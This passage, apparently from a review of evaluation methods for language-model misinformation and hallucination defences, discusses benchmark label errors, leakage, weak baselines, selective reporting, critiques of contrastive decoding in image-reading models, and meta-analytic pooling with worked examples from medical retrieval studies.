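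*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model generates arguments that a reply breaks a written safety policy, another generates arguments defending the reply, and a third gives the verdict. The paper reports that the system uncovered some wrong labels in existing safety benchmarks. Because the system itself flagged the items, the audit could miss any label error that the system also makes, and correcting the flagged labels would tend to raise the system's own score.

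Their results give a separate reason to examine the ToxicChat benchmark. None of the 21 systems they compared was more than 77% accurate on it, although several reached 98% on XSTest. Wrong labels could explain this, but so could difficult items or labels based on a different definition of "unsafe".

A test item can also be unsuitable even when its label follows the benchmark's own rules. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts that included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break the provider's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A defence that made a model refuse all ten would look safer on this test but would mostly block reasonable requests.

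### Out-of-date answers and leaked questions

Reference answers can become outdated within a few years, for example if the question asks who leads a country. This is a bigger problem for retrieval and knowledge editing, which are supposed to supply newer facts, than for other defences.

Suppose retrieval lowers the true rate of false answers from 40% to 30%, but the reference answers to 5% of the questions are out of date. If the plain model gives the old answer to all of those questions, the judge wrongly accepts them and the model's observed rate is 35%. If the system with retrieval gives the new answer to all of them, the judge wrongly rejects them and its observed rate is also 35%, which hides the real gain of 10 points. A reviewer should check when the reference answers were last updated, especially for studies of retrieval.

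Leakage happens when test questions and their answers get into a model's training data, so the model can answer from memory. Suppose 30% of the questions have leaked and the model always answers those correctly. A defence that lowers the false-answer rate from 40% to 30% on questions that haven't leaked would lower it from 28% to 21% on the whole test. The measured reduction is then 7 points instead of 10, although the relative reduction is still 25%.

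If only the defended version was exposed to the leaked answers, perhaps through the data used to train the defence, the rate would fall from 40% to 21% and the gain would look almost twice as large as it is. A defence that uses retrieval can get a similar advantage by finding a web page that lists the test's answers. Researchers can check for leakage by testing both versions on newly written questions. For retrieval, they can block pages that contain the test.

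### Shared test sets

A meta-analysis can average out some errors that differ from study to study, but not errors in a test set that every study uses. If 25 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions had wrong reference answers, ten papers that used the full set would all have the same 25 errors. The papers would also share any peculiarity in the choice of questions, so treating them as ten independent studies would make the pooled estimate look more precise than it is.

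Benchmarks with different names can share questions. *The Illusion of Progress* and *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* both draw on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but the second repackages the questions in a new benchmark called EMBER. *The Illusion of Progress* also shares a judge, GPT-4o-mini, with *When LLM Defenses Backfire*. For every study, a reviewer should record the original source of the questions, the version of the reference answers and the judge. If most of the evidence comes from one test set or one judge, re-scoring a sample of the answers with human labels would probably be more informative than adding another paper that uses the same test set or judge.

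## Weak baselines and selective reporting

Even with a reliable judge and a clean test set, the reported gain from a defence can be too large for two reasons. The baseline may be weaker than it should be, and the researchers may have published only their better results.

### How a weak baseline enlarges a gain

Suppose a model with a defence gives false answers to 24% of questions, and we change only the baseline it is compared with.

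| Baseline | Baseline's false-answer rate | Apparent gain in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair: same model, tuning, computation and judge | 30% | 6 | −20% |
| Old: the previous version of the model | 40% | 16 | −40% |
| Untuned: default instructions | 34% | 10 | −29% |
| Less computation: one answer per question instead of ten | 33% | 9 | −27% |
| Copied: a score from an earlier paper with a stricter judge | 36% | 12 | −33% |

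If the baseline is an older version of the model, the defence's measured benefit includes everything else that improved between the two versions. A fair baseline also uses as much computation as the defence. For example, if a defence generates ten answers and compares them, the baseline would also generate ten and keep the most common one. If the baseline score is copied from an earlier paper, the prompt, judge and version of the test set may all differ from the new paper's.

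Uneven tuning can make a useless method appear to beat the baseline. Suppose researchers try 20 settings of such a method, each with the baseline's true false-answer rate of 30%, and run the baseline once. The best of 20 independent results is on average 1.87 standard errors better than their mean. On 1,000 questions the standard error is 1.45 points, so the best setting would appear to beat the baseline by about 2.7 points, and on 100 questions by about 8.6. The advantage is smaller, but still present, when every setting faces the same questions, because their sampling errors are then correlated.

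Researchers who test a defence only against fixed attacks can also overestimate how well it would do against adversaries who adapt.

### Contrastive decoding in models that read images

Language models that accept images sometimes mention objects that aren't in the picture. Contrastive decoding, a form of altered decoding, is a popular remedy. The software runs the model twice for each word, once normally and once on an input corrupted to make such mistakes more likely. It then adjusts the normal scores:

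adjusted score = normal score + α × (normal score − corrupted score)

Words that the corrupted run favours should lose ground. The strength, α, is usually 1. Three well-known versions differ in how they corrupt the input. VCD adds noise to the image, ICD adds a misleading instruction to the prompt, and SID keeps only the least informative parts of the image. (This ICD stands for instruction contrastive decoding and is not the text method with the same initials that Liu and colleagues credit with a 63% reduction.)

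All three methods also include a plausibility constraint, which discards any word whose normal probability is below a set fraction, usually a tenth, of the most probable word's. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, asked a model called LLaVA-v1.5-7B whether an image contained a mobile phone. The model gave "No", the right answer, a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Ordinary sampling picks answers at random according to these probabilities, so it would be wrong 8.8% of the time. A tenth of 91.2% is 9.12%, so the constraint removes "Yes" and the model always answers this question correctly. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word, gives the same result without a second run.

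A contrastive method can therefore beat a sampling baseline even if the contrast does nothing. In July 2026, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, examined whether this explains the published gains. They compared the methods with four controls:

- greedy decoding;
- sampling with the plausibility constraint but no contrast;
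- a single constant added to the score for "Yes" on every question, whatever the image;
- random noise with the same average and spread as the contrastive adjustment.

The first two controls cover three models, which described 500 photographs. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that mention at least one object that isn't in the photograph, so lower is better.

| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
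|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

On Qwen, VCD is 8% better than the plain model when the plain model uses sampling, but 26% worse when it uses greedy decoding. The constraint alone beat VCD on all three models and SID on two. With 500 images, each percentage has a standard error of about 2 points, so the small gap between SID and greedy decoding on LLaVA could be due to chance. The paper's conclusion covers ICD, but the table has no row for it.

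Replacing the real adjustment with noise worked at least as well. On LLaVA, where lower scores are better, noise scored 51.4% compared with 57.2% for VCD's adjustment, and 51.5% compared with 51.8% for SID's.

Bendre and colleagues tested the constant adjustment on 9,000 questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in an image. "Yes" is correct for half of the questions, but LLaVA with greedy decoding answered "Yes" to only 41%, so almost anything that pushes it towards "Yes" can raise its accuracy. Greedy decoding scored 85.5%, VCD and ICD 85.0%, SID 85.9%, and the best constant 86.9%. The researchers chose and scored that constant on the same questions, which favours it. A fairer comparison replaces each method's adjustments with their average. This raised VCD's accuracy to 86.5% and SID's to 86.4%, and lowered ICD's to 84.9%. The variation in adjustments between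 questions, the only part that could carry information about the image, therefore added at most 0.1 points.

Bendre and colleagues also tested directly whether each method's adjustment pushes the model away from "Yes" more often when the object is absent. For the questions that LLaVA answered "Yes", they calculated an AUROC (0.5 for guessing) for how well this push separates wrong answers from right ones. VCD scored 0.52, ICD 0.64 and SID 0.69. An artificial adjustment built from an estimate of whether the object was present scored 0.89, so the test could have detected a method that worked as intended. They consider all three methods too weak to be useful, but the scores support that conclusion better for VCD than for SID. This test covered one model and one benchmark.

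Yin and colleagues had earlier tested two sham methods that were not expected to reduce false content. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changed the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" were close. On one set of POPE questions, greedy decoding scored 87.1%, VCD scored 88.6%, and the sham methods scored 87.6% and 89.6% respectively. On another set, where the model already said "Yes" too often, VCD lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

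Yin and colleagues overstate the constraint's effect in their NeurIPS paper. They write that it accounts for nearly all of the gain over sampling and adds about 2.5% by itself. Across the nine comparisons in their table, the constraint added 1.2 to 1.6 points, with an average of 1.4. VCD gained more in all nine, with an average of 2.0, so the constraint could explain about 70% of VCD's gain.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, agree that the constraint and a bias towards "Yes" inflate scores, but they don't conclude that contrastive decoding never works. They removed the constraint and gave four models multiple-choice questions about 2,000 images. The table shows accuracy on questions with one right answer. It includes a fourth method, AvisC, which changes how the model uses parts of the image.

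| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InstructBLIP-7B | InstructBLIP-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.1% | 87.2% | 47.2% | 21.8% |
| VCD | 69.2% | 85.1% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| ICD | 77.5% | 87.7% | 41.7% | 12.8% |
| SID | 81.5% | 93.0% | 50.1% | 31.6% |
| AvisC | 83.1% | 91.0% | 71.3% | 39.8% |

VCD fails here too, whereas SID and AvisC improve every model. But Chen and colleagues scored these answers by sampling, so part of the improvement could come from making the models' sampling less random. A greedy decoding baseline would help settle this. They also measured whether the adjustment favours the true object over the false ones. On the smaller LLaVA, it did so on 98% of questions for AvisC, 75% for SID and 42% for VCD. Three of the four authors have developed a contrastive method, which may make them more sympathetic to the approach.

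The case against VCD is strong, but the one against SID is unresolved. The developers of VCD, ICD and SID may dispute the criticism, and none of the three papers is a reply from them. All three papers study errors about images, mostly objects that aren't there, and don't test the text-only versions of contrastive decoding that Liu and colleagues survey. Contrastive decoding began with text, though, and running the same controls there would take few resources.

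### Three earlier surveys of weak comparisons

Researchers in other fields have found similar problems by comparing published results. In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) studied document retrieval, the task of ranking documents for a search query. They found dozens of papers claiming better results, often with statistical significance, but little evidence that retrieval had improved in a decade.

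*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a workshop paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, describes a survey of 11 years of papers from one major conference and five years from another. They found 108 papers with scores on test collections from TREC, an evaluation programme for search systems, and plotted the baseline and improved scores by year. Both sets of scores stayed roughly level. Many baselines were worse than the median system originally entered in TREC.

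Terrier, a free search system, scored 0.248 out of 1 on one TREC collection, higher than all but four of the results published since Terrier's release in 2005. A paper could truthfully report a 21% gain for raising a score from 0.19 to 0.23 on this collection, even though the improved system would still score below Terrier.

Scores on one web search task kept rising, so the stagnation was not universal. Weak baselines may also not be its only cause. Some retrieval researchers have argued that the older ranking formulas already did about as well as people, which left little room for improvement. But critics in the field made the same complaint about baselines a decade later, when researchers began using neural networks for search.

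*What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz et al., 2020) surveyed 81 papers on pruning, which shrinks a neural network by removing some of its parameters, and concluded that the literature couldn't show which technique works best. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no earlier pruning method, and another quarter with only one. The papers used 49 datasets and 195 combinations of dataset and network design, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 papers.

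Blalock and colleagues also pruned more than 800 networks themselves. In one experiment, they trained two copies of the same network with different training settings, then pruned both copies with the same two methods. The worse method, applied to one copy, appeared to beat the better method applied to the other, even when they compared changes in accuracy instead of final accuracy. Subtracting the baseline score therefore doesn't fully correct for a different starting model, which is a problem for anyone who pools before-and-after differences. If one defence improves a model's score by 10 points and another defence improves a different model's score by 8, those gains don't show which defence is better.

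The survey also found that many papers confirmed that pruning can shrink a network considerably with little loss of accuracy, and that many methods beat removing parameters at random, at least when they remove a lot. A literature with poor comparisons can therefore still show that a general approach works. Three years later, *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) again examined the fairness of comparisons in pruning, so the problem had evidently persisted.

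The largest of the three surveys, *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021), covers 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 and records how each one compared its systems. Almost 99% used BLEU, a text-overlap score. Few papers copied scores from earlier papers before 2015, but nearly 40% did in 2019 and 2020. In the same two years, 38.5% claimed that a method was superior after comparing systems that used different data.

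Marie and colleagues measured how much these shortcuts can change a BLEU score. One Japanese-to-English system's translations scored 25.5, and the same translations scored 27.8 when the software normalised punctuation and split the text into words differently. A paper that copied one of these scores and calculated its own the other way could report a gain of 2.3 points for identical output. In another test, they changed only the maximum length of an English-to-German system's training sentences. Halving the limit from 120 to 60 word pieces lowered BLEU from 30.9 to 26.6.

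A reviewer of misinformation defences can use Armstrong and colleagues' approach without running any models, by listing the baseline score and gain from every paper that uses the same model and test set. If most papers report a false-answer rate near 30% for the plain model and one reports 45%, that paper's gain needs an explanation before the reviewer pools it with the others. SheepDog's gain on LUN would stand out in this list because its baseline did little better than guessing.

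### The largest of many results

A fair baseline doesn't help if readers see only the best results. Suppose 48 defences have true gains that average 10 points, with a standard deviation of 12, and that the gains follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The largest of 48 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.23 standard deviations above the mean:

expected largest gain = 10 + 2.23 × 12 ≈ 37 points

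An author could honestly write "up to 37 points" about a group of methods that typically gain 10. About 20% of the distribution of gains lies below zero, so roughly 10 of the 48 defences would make results worse.

The maximum also depends on the number of results collected. With 10 defences from the same distribution, the largest gain is expected to be about 28 points, and with 200 it is about 43. Including more papers can therefore raise a survey's "up to" figure, including "up to 63%", even if the methods are no better.

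The example so far assumes that every study measures its gain perfectly. If each study instead has a standard error of 5 points, which is about right for a test with 180 questions, the observed gains have a standard deviation of √(12² + 5²) = 13. The largest observed gain is then about 39 points, but the true gain in that study averages only 35, because the study with the largest observed gain usually has a measurement error in its favour as well as a large true gain. This gap grows as the tests get smaller.

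Unpublished failures affect the average as well as the maximum. If the teams behind the 10 harmful defences never write them up, the remaining defences have an average true gain of about 14 points instead of 10. The pooled estimate would then be too high even if every published result were accurate.

Selection also happens within a paper. A team might test a defence on four models and five test sets, which gives 20 results, and report the six that look best. Readers can't distinguish the resulting paper from one whose team planned six tests and reported them all. The expected maximum shows how much this selection can inflate the reported results, but correcting for it requires knowing how many results the team obtained, and papers that report selectively are unlikely to include that number.

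### Funnel plots and selection models

Medical reviewers often look for missing studies with a funnel plot. Each study is a dot, with its effect size on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the most precise studies at the top. If nothing is missing, the small studies at the bottom scatter widely and evenly around the pooled estimate, and the dots form an upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results remain unpublished, one bottom corner is empty.

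A funnel plot assumes that failed studies are more likely to go unpublished if they are small. A large trial takes years and involves many people, so it will probably be published whatever it finds. A benchmark study can take much less effort, even when the test set is large. TruthfulQA has a fixed set of 817 questions, and a team can run it in an afternoon and leave a bad result unpublished as easily as it could with 100 questions. If publication doesn't depend on the size of the test set, failures will be missing from the top of the funnel, where the large studies are, as well as the bottom.

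Suppose that, for the 48 defences, teams publish only when the observed gain is above zero. The published gains then average 15.0 points among tests with a standard error of 5 points, and 14.4 among tests with a standard error of 2, which requires more than 1,000 questions. The true average is 10 for both. The whole funnel plot shifts by more than 4 points but stays almost symmetric, so a reviewer who checked its symmetry would probably find nothing wrong.

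An asymmetric funnel plot can be equally misleading. Small test sets may contain harder, hand-written questions on which defences work better or worse. The plot would then be asymmetric because the tests differ, even if every result had been published.

In a selection model, the analyst assumes a rule for how likely a result is to be published, usually based on its P value, and estimates that rule together with the average effect. For example, the model might estimate that non-significant results are a quarter as likely to be published as significant ones. Each published non-significant result then represents about four that teams obtained, so the model gives it more weight, which lowers the pooled estimate.

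A correction for selective reporting is only as good as its assumption about how results are selected. Marie and colleagues found that the share of machine translation papers with a significance test never exceeded 65% in any year and fell sharply after 2016. Authors who never calculate a P value can't be selecting their results by it. They may instead publish whatever beats the best previous score. There would then be no jump in the number of results just below P = 0.05, and a model that relies on that jump might make little or no correction. Outsiders also often can't calculate the right P value, because both systems answered the same questions and the paper doesn't report how their errors overlap.

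An analyst could build a model with a more realistic publication rule, such as one where only results above zero are published. With a few dozen studies, several rules would probably fit the data about equally well but lead to different pooled estimates. The reasonable course is to report the estimate under each rule and treat the spread as part of the uncertainty.

### Remedies

Statistical corrections after publication are weak, so most of the useful remedies are for the researchers who run the tests.

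A team should tune the baseline as thoroughly as its own method. If it tries 20 settings of its own method, it should try 20 of the baseline, with the same amount of computation, and choose the best of each on questions it doesn't use for the final score. This removes the advantage that its method would get by chance from having more tries. The team should also publish the number of settings it tried. Blalock and colleagues add that all methods should use identical code as far as possible, since small differences in software can change scores by more than the gain under study.

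A sham control keeps everything about a defence except the part that is supposed to work, much as a placebo does in a drug trial. The random noise in the contrastive-decoding study is one example. Others would suit different families of method:

| Defence | Possible sham |
|---|---|
| Self-checking prompt | An instruction of the same length to rewrite the answer, without looking for errors |
| Retrieval | Documents of the same length on an unrelated topic |
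| Training to abstain | The original model, declining the same share of questions at random |
| Filter | Blocking the same share of answers at random |

If a sham version of a defence does as well as the defence itself, the explanation for the gain is wrong, though the gain may still be useful. For example, a developer who wants fewer invented objects in image descriptions can adopt greedy decoding from Bendre and colleagues' results and ignore the rest. Yin and colleagues also ask researchers to report how many correct answers a method made wrong. Readers could then identify methods that mostly push every answer in one direction.

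Reporting every run means publishing the score for each model, test set, setting and random seed, including the failures. An appendix or data file is enough. Readers can then calculate the average and spread instead of relying on a maximum. Armstrong and colleagues went further and built a public database of retrieval results, so that reviewers could compare a new score with earlier results. They admitted that this was difficult for authors, because few new methods appeared competitive with established systems and papers about the others might be rejected. That is also a reason not to expect authors to do it voluntarily.

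Preregistration means publishing a study's plan before seeing any results. For a misinformation defence, the plan would name the models, the test set, the baseline and its tuning budget, the judge, the treatment of abstentions and the main outcome. Readers could then check whether the paper reports what the team set out to measure. A registry of plans would also reveal unpublished studies, which funnel plots cannot do reliably in this literature.

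Preregistration is less convincing for benchmark studies because the tests are fast and the questions are usually public. A team can run the whole experiment one day and register its plan the next, which a drug company can't do with a three-year trial. The plan is more convincing when the final test uses questions that nobody on the team has seen, for example because an outside group holds them back until after registration.

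## Pooling results that disagree

Studies can disagree even when every baseline is fair and nobody has left out a bad result. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, a paper on interpreting descriptions of epileptic seizures, summarises three medical tests of retrieval. Retrieval eliminated hallucinated answers on questions about radiology contrast agents and cut them by more than 40% on public health questions. But on questions about antibiotics that prevent infective endocarditis, a heart infection, it left one model's accuracy about the same and lowered that of two others.

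Before pooling results like these, a reviewer has to decide whether the studies measured the same effect and differ only by chance, or measured several different effects. The two assumptions lead to different formulas and often to very different confidence intervals.

### Common-effect and random-effects models

Let y be a study's effect size and s its standard error. The common-effect model assumes that every study estimates the same true effect, so their results differ only because of sampling error. The pooled estimate is the weighted average Σwy ÷ Σw, with the inverse-variance weight w = 1/s². The standard error of the pooled estimate is 1 ÷ √Σw.

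Under the random-effects model, each study has its own true effect, drawn from a distribution with mean μ and variance τ² (tau squared). Pooling then estimates μ, the average true effect. Each study's weight becomes 1/(s² + τ²), and the standard error is again 1 divided by the square root of the summed weights.

Three statistics describe the disagreement between studies:

- Q = Σw(y − pooled estimate)², calculated with the common-effect weights. If the studies differ only by chance, Q is k − 1 on average.
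- I² = (Q − (k − 1)) ÷ Q, or zero if that is negative. It estimates the share of the variation in results that sampling error does not explain.
- τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) ÷ (Σw − Σw²/Σw), again with a minimum of zero. This version is the DerSimonian–Laird estimator, one of several. Its square root, τ, is the standard deviation of the true effects.

Suppose five studies of one defence report the log odds ratio for a correct answer as 0.10, 0.30, 0.60, 1.00 and 1.50, each with a standard error of 0.20. As odds ratios, these are 1.11, 1.35, 1.82, 2.72 and 4.48, so all five estimates show a benefit. Each study has the same weight, 1/0.20² = 25, so the pooled log odds ratio is the plain average, 0.70.

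The squared distances from 0.70 add up to 1.26, so Q is 25 × 1.26 = 31.5, compared with about 4 expected from chance alone. I² is 27.5/31.5, or 87%, and τ² is 27.5/100, or 0.275. The next table shows the results of each method on the same data.

| Result | On the log scale | As an odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled estimate, both models | 0.70 | 2.01 |
| Common-effect 95% confidence interval | 0.70 ± 1.96 × 0.089 | 1.69 to 2.40 |
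| Random-effects 95% confidence interval | 0.70 ± 1.96 × 0.251 | 1.23 to 3.29 |
| The same with the Hartung–Knapp correction | 0.70 ± 2.78 × 0.251 | 1.00 to 4.04 |
| 95% prediction interval | 0.70 ± 3.18 × 0.581 | about 0.3 to 13 |

The common-effect interval is the narrowest because it does not account for differences between the studies' true effects. The results of four of the five studies it summarises fall outside it.

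The ordinary random-effects interval treats τ² as known, but five studies give only a rough estimate of it. In this example, a 95% confidence interval for τ² runs from about 0.07 to 2.6. The Hartung–Knapp correction allows for this uncertainty by calculating the standard error from the observed scatter of the results and replacing the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Here the standard error happens to stay at 0.251, so only the multiplier changes. The corrected interval reaches almost exactly to 1, the value for no effect.

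### The prediction interval

All three confidence intervals describe the average effect. A developer who wants to use the defence on a new model or topic needs to know how far the effect there could be from the average. The prediction interval answers that question:

pooled estimate ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the random-effects standard error, and t comes from the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, which is 3 in this example. (Some software uses k − 1, which narrows the interval to between 0.4 and 10.) For a model that answers 50% of questions correctly, the pooled odds ratio of 2.01 would mean 67% with the defence. The prediction interval corresponds to accuracies from 24% to 93%, so the defence could do serious harm in the next setting. Under the model's assumptions, it has about a one-in-six chance of doing at least some harm.

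None of the five studies found any harm, so the possibility of harm comes from the assumption that true effects follow a bell-shaped distribution, which five results are too few to test. The interval is better read as showing how little we can infer about a sixth study from five scattered results than as a forecast.

Papers report I² far more often than the prediction interval, but I² can't replace it. If each study had used four times as many questions and found the same five effects, I² would rise from 87% to 97%. Benchmark studies with thousands of questions therefore tend to produce a very high I² even when the differences between them are too small to matter to a user. τ² and the prediction interval show how large the differences are.

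The choice between the common-effect and random-effects models can also change the pooled estimate when studies differ in size. Suppose the study with the smallest effect, 0.10, had used 16 times as many questions, which would lower its standard error to 0.05. It would then get 80% of the weight in the common-effect model, for a pooled odds ratio of 1.28, but only 22% in the random-effects model, for an odds ratio of 1.99. The extra weight that the random-effects model gives small studies becomes a problem if their failures are more likely to have gone unpublished.

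### Forty results from one paper

Both models treat each result as independent, but a single paper can supply 40 results by testing ten language models with four prompts each. Suppose the paper with the largest effect had done this on the same set of questions, and all 40 log odds ratios were 1.50. A reviewer who entered them as separate studies would have 44 results. The pooled odds ratio would rise from 2.01 to 4.09, with a random-effects confidence interval from 3.7 to 4.5. The estimate would look far more precise, although there would still be only five papers.

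The 40 results are alike for two reasons. They use the same questions, so an unusually easy set raises all of them. They also have the same team, judge and version of the defence, so their true effects are probably similar. If each result has a standard error of 0.20 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average of all 40 has a standard error of 0.18, only slightly less than that of a single result.

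Published reviews face the same problem. In *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions*, Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues (2026) pooled 207 accuracy scores from 41 articles on biomedical exam questions. Their methods section describes no correction for scores from the same article. There are about five scores per article, and if those had a correlation of 0.5, the 207 would carry roughly as much information as 68 independent scores. The published confidence intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

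Repeated runs make the responses within a single study dependent on each other. *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* asked each system 130 neurology questions four times and counted 520 responses. GPT-4o answered 60% correctly without retrieval and 87% with it, an odds ratio of 4.3. If the 520 responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 3.1 to 5.8. If a model's answers to a repeated question were always of the same quality, only 130 responses would be independent, and the interval would be 2.3 to 7.9. The correct interval lies between these two, and the gain is large either way, but the choice of assumption could change the study's weight in a pool by a factor of four.

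The simplest remedy is to keep one result per paper. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, allowed at most one baseline and one augmented system per paper on the same benchmark. They wrote the rule down before extracting any data, which stops reviewers from choosing the results they prefer. But under the same rule they took the numbers from each paper's abstract, where authors tend to put their best results. Averaging all of a paper's comparable results would avoid this bias.

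A multilevel model keeps all of the results and splits the variation between them into levels:

result = μ + difference between papers + difference within the paper + sampling error

Whatever makes one paper differ from the others shifts all of its results by the same amount, so 40 results from one paper don't count as 40 separate pieces of evidence about that difference. If the variance between papers is 0.275 and the variance within them is 0.05, the paper with 40 results gets about 1.3 times the weight of a paper with one. The pooled odds ratio is then 2.11 instead of 4.09. When several papers use the same test set, the analyst can add a term for the test set.

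The simple version of this model still treats sampling errors within a paper as independent, which is wrong if all 40 results use the same questions. Reviewers rarely have the question-by-question data that would reveal the correlation. Robust variance estimation gets round this by adding up each paper's weighted deviations from the pooled estimate before squaring them:

variance = Σ(sum of w × deviation within each paper)² ÷ (Σw)²

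Deviations from the pooled estimate add up and increase the variance if a paper's results all deviate in the same direction, but partly cancel if they don't. The analyst doesn't need to know how correlated a paper's results are, but different papers must still be independent of each other.

The method corrects only the standard error. For the 44 equally weighted results, it would raise the standard error from 0.05 to 0.09 but leave the pooled odds ratio at 4.09, so analysts often combine it with weights from a multilevel model. It also needs a reasonable number of papers. With only five, one of which supplies most of the results, even versions with a small-sample correction would be unreliable.

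Reviewers also have to notice when two papers describe the same experiment. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* found no statistically significant gain from retrieval, and the disappointing test in *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* was on the same topic. A reviewer would have to check whether both papers report the same test before counting them as separate failures.

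### Meta-regression

A large τ² invites the question of why the effects differ. Meta-regression tries to answer it by adding a characteristic of the studies, x, to the random-effects model:

true effect = β₀ + β₁x + remaining difference

If x is 1 for studies with a human judge and 0 for the rest, β₁ estimates how much larger the effect is with a human judge. Analysts compare τ² with and without x to see how much of the between-study variation it explains.

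With enough data, a meta-analysis can help explain why results disagree. Cheverko and colleagues found that the version of OpenAI's model explained 55% of the variation in accuracy. Pooled accuracy was 59% for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, 82% for GPT-4 and 90% for a group of later models. The type of question, its source and the chance of finding the answers online each explained 3% or less. The underlying model is therefore likely to matter a great deal when studies of defences are pooled.

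Their regression gives an odds ratio of 3.13 for GPT-4 against the older versions, and they describe GPT-4 as about three times more likely to answer correctly. This mistakes an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities. GPT-4 was correct 82% of the time and the older versions 59%, so GPT-4 was only about 1.4 times as likely to answer correctly.

With few studies, a meta-regression can easily appear to explain their disagreement by chance. In the five-study example, suppose the two studies with the largest effects happened to use the same judge and the other three used a different one. The judge would appear to explain 84% of τ², and the difference would be statistically significant. But if two of the five studies share a characteristic at random, there is a one-in-ten chance that they are the two with the largest effects. A reviewer who tried ten unrelated characteristics of this kind would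 have a 65% chance of finding at least one shared by exactly those two studies.

Deeks and colleagues advise against meta-regression with fewer than about ten studies. Even with more, it compares studies that differ in many ways at once. If the papers with human judges also use older models, the regression may attribute to the judges a difference that comes from the models. Choosing which study characteristics to test before seeing the results reduces the risk of a chance finding, but it doesn't separate the effects of characteristics that occur together.

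### Rare diseases: a contrast between studies

Nguyen and colleagues searched six databases for tests of language models that diagnose rare diseases. From 902 records they kept 15 studies with 19 results, covering 39,529 cases. They pooled the share of cases in which the model ranked the correct diagnosis first and got 43.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 35.1% to 51.6% and an I² of 99.6%. Their τ² implies a prediction interval from about 10% to 81%, so the pooled figure is of very little use for predicting how a system would do on a new test set.

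They then compared eight augmented systems, which used retrieval, several steps of reasoning with tools, or training on medical data, with eleven standalone models. Pooled accuracy was 52.5% for the augmented systems and 35.4% for the standalone models. The 17-point difference was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but that doesn't by itself show that augmentation caused it.

The two groups are hard to compare because most of their results come from different tests. Both results on the Phenopacket Store, a collection in which more than half of the diseases affect fewer than one person in a million, are from standalone models, which scored 19.9% and 23.6%. The augmented group includes RareSeek, which scored 68.4% on records from the institution whose data it was trained on, but 39.2% on RareBench, an independent benchmark.

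The table shows how much the choice of tests matters. It uses plain averages of the 19 results, so its first row differs slightly from the published estimates.

| Results compared | Augmented | Standalone | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 52.5% | 37.5% | 15.0 |
| Without the Phenopacket Store, and with RareSeek's independent score | 48.8% | 41.0% | 7.9 |
| Only systems with no matching baseline or augmented version | 47.9% | 38.6% | 9.3 |
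| Only the four papers that tested both on the same cases | 57.1% | 35.5% | 21.6 |

Moving two results out of one group and replacing one in the other nearly halves the gap, even though the systems are the same. But the four papers with a matched comparison show a larger gap than the whole collection. Confounding can therefore exaggerate a benefit or hide part of it, and it isn't obvious in advance which will happen.

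The matched comparisons are the best evidence in the review that augmentation helps, since all four favour it, but the gains vary widely, at 4.5, 14.2, 31.6 and 36 points. Pooling them gives an odds ratio of about 2.5, but the Hartung–Knapp interval runs from 0.9 to 7.3. In each paper, the researchers tested their own system against a baseline they chose, and the 36-point gain comes from only 100 cases.

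Nguyen and colleagues looked for an explanation in the differences between benchmarks. Pooled accuracy was 52.0% on RareBench and 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store, a 30-point gap that is larger than the one between augmented and standalone systems. This comparison has a similar weakness to the one between system types, because two of the six RareBench results are from augmented systems and neither of the Phenopacket Store results is. A large gap remains when only standalone models are counted, with unweighted averages of about 44% on RareBench and 22% on the Phenopacket Store.

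The share of very rare diseases in a benchmark explains part of the heterogeneity. Standalone accuracy fell by 5.8 points for every 10-point rise in that share. But the benchmarks RareBench and MAC Medline have almost the same share, and standalone models scored 32–46% on RareBench and 16–20% on MAC Medline. MAC Medline has one case per disease, while RareBench often has several. Nguyen and colleagues call their analysis of rare diseases exploratory because they chose it after augmentation and input format failed to explain the heterogeneity.

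They also rated all 19 results at high risk of bias, most often because the test cases may have leaked into training data. They say the pooled estimates summarise varied tests and can't predict performance in practice. Any report that quotes "52.5% against 35.4%" should include these caveats.

### Retrieval in biomedicine: each system against its own baseline

A 2025 meta-analysis of retrieval in biomedicine avoided the main problem by comparing each system that used retrieval with a baseline model without it. The pooled odds ratio was 1.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 1.53. An odds ratio of 1.35 would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 57%.

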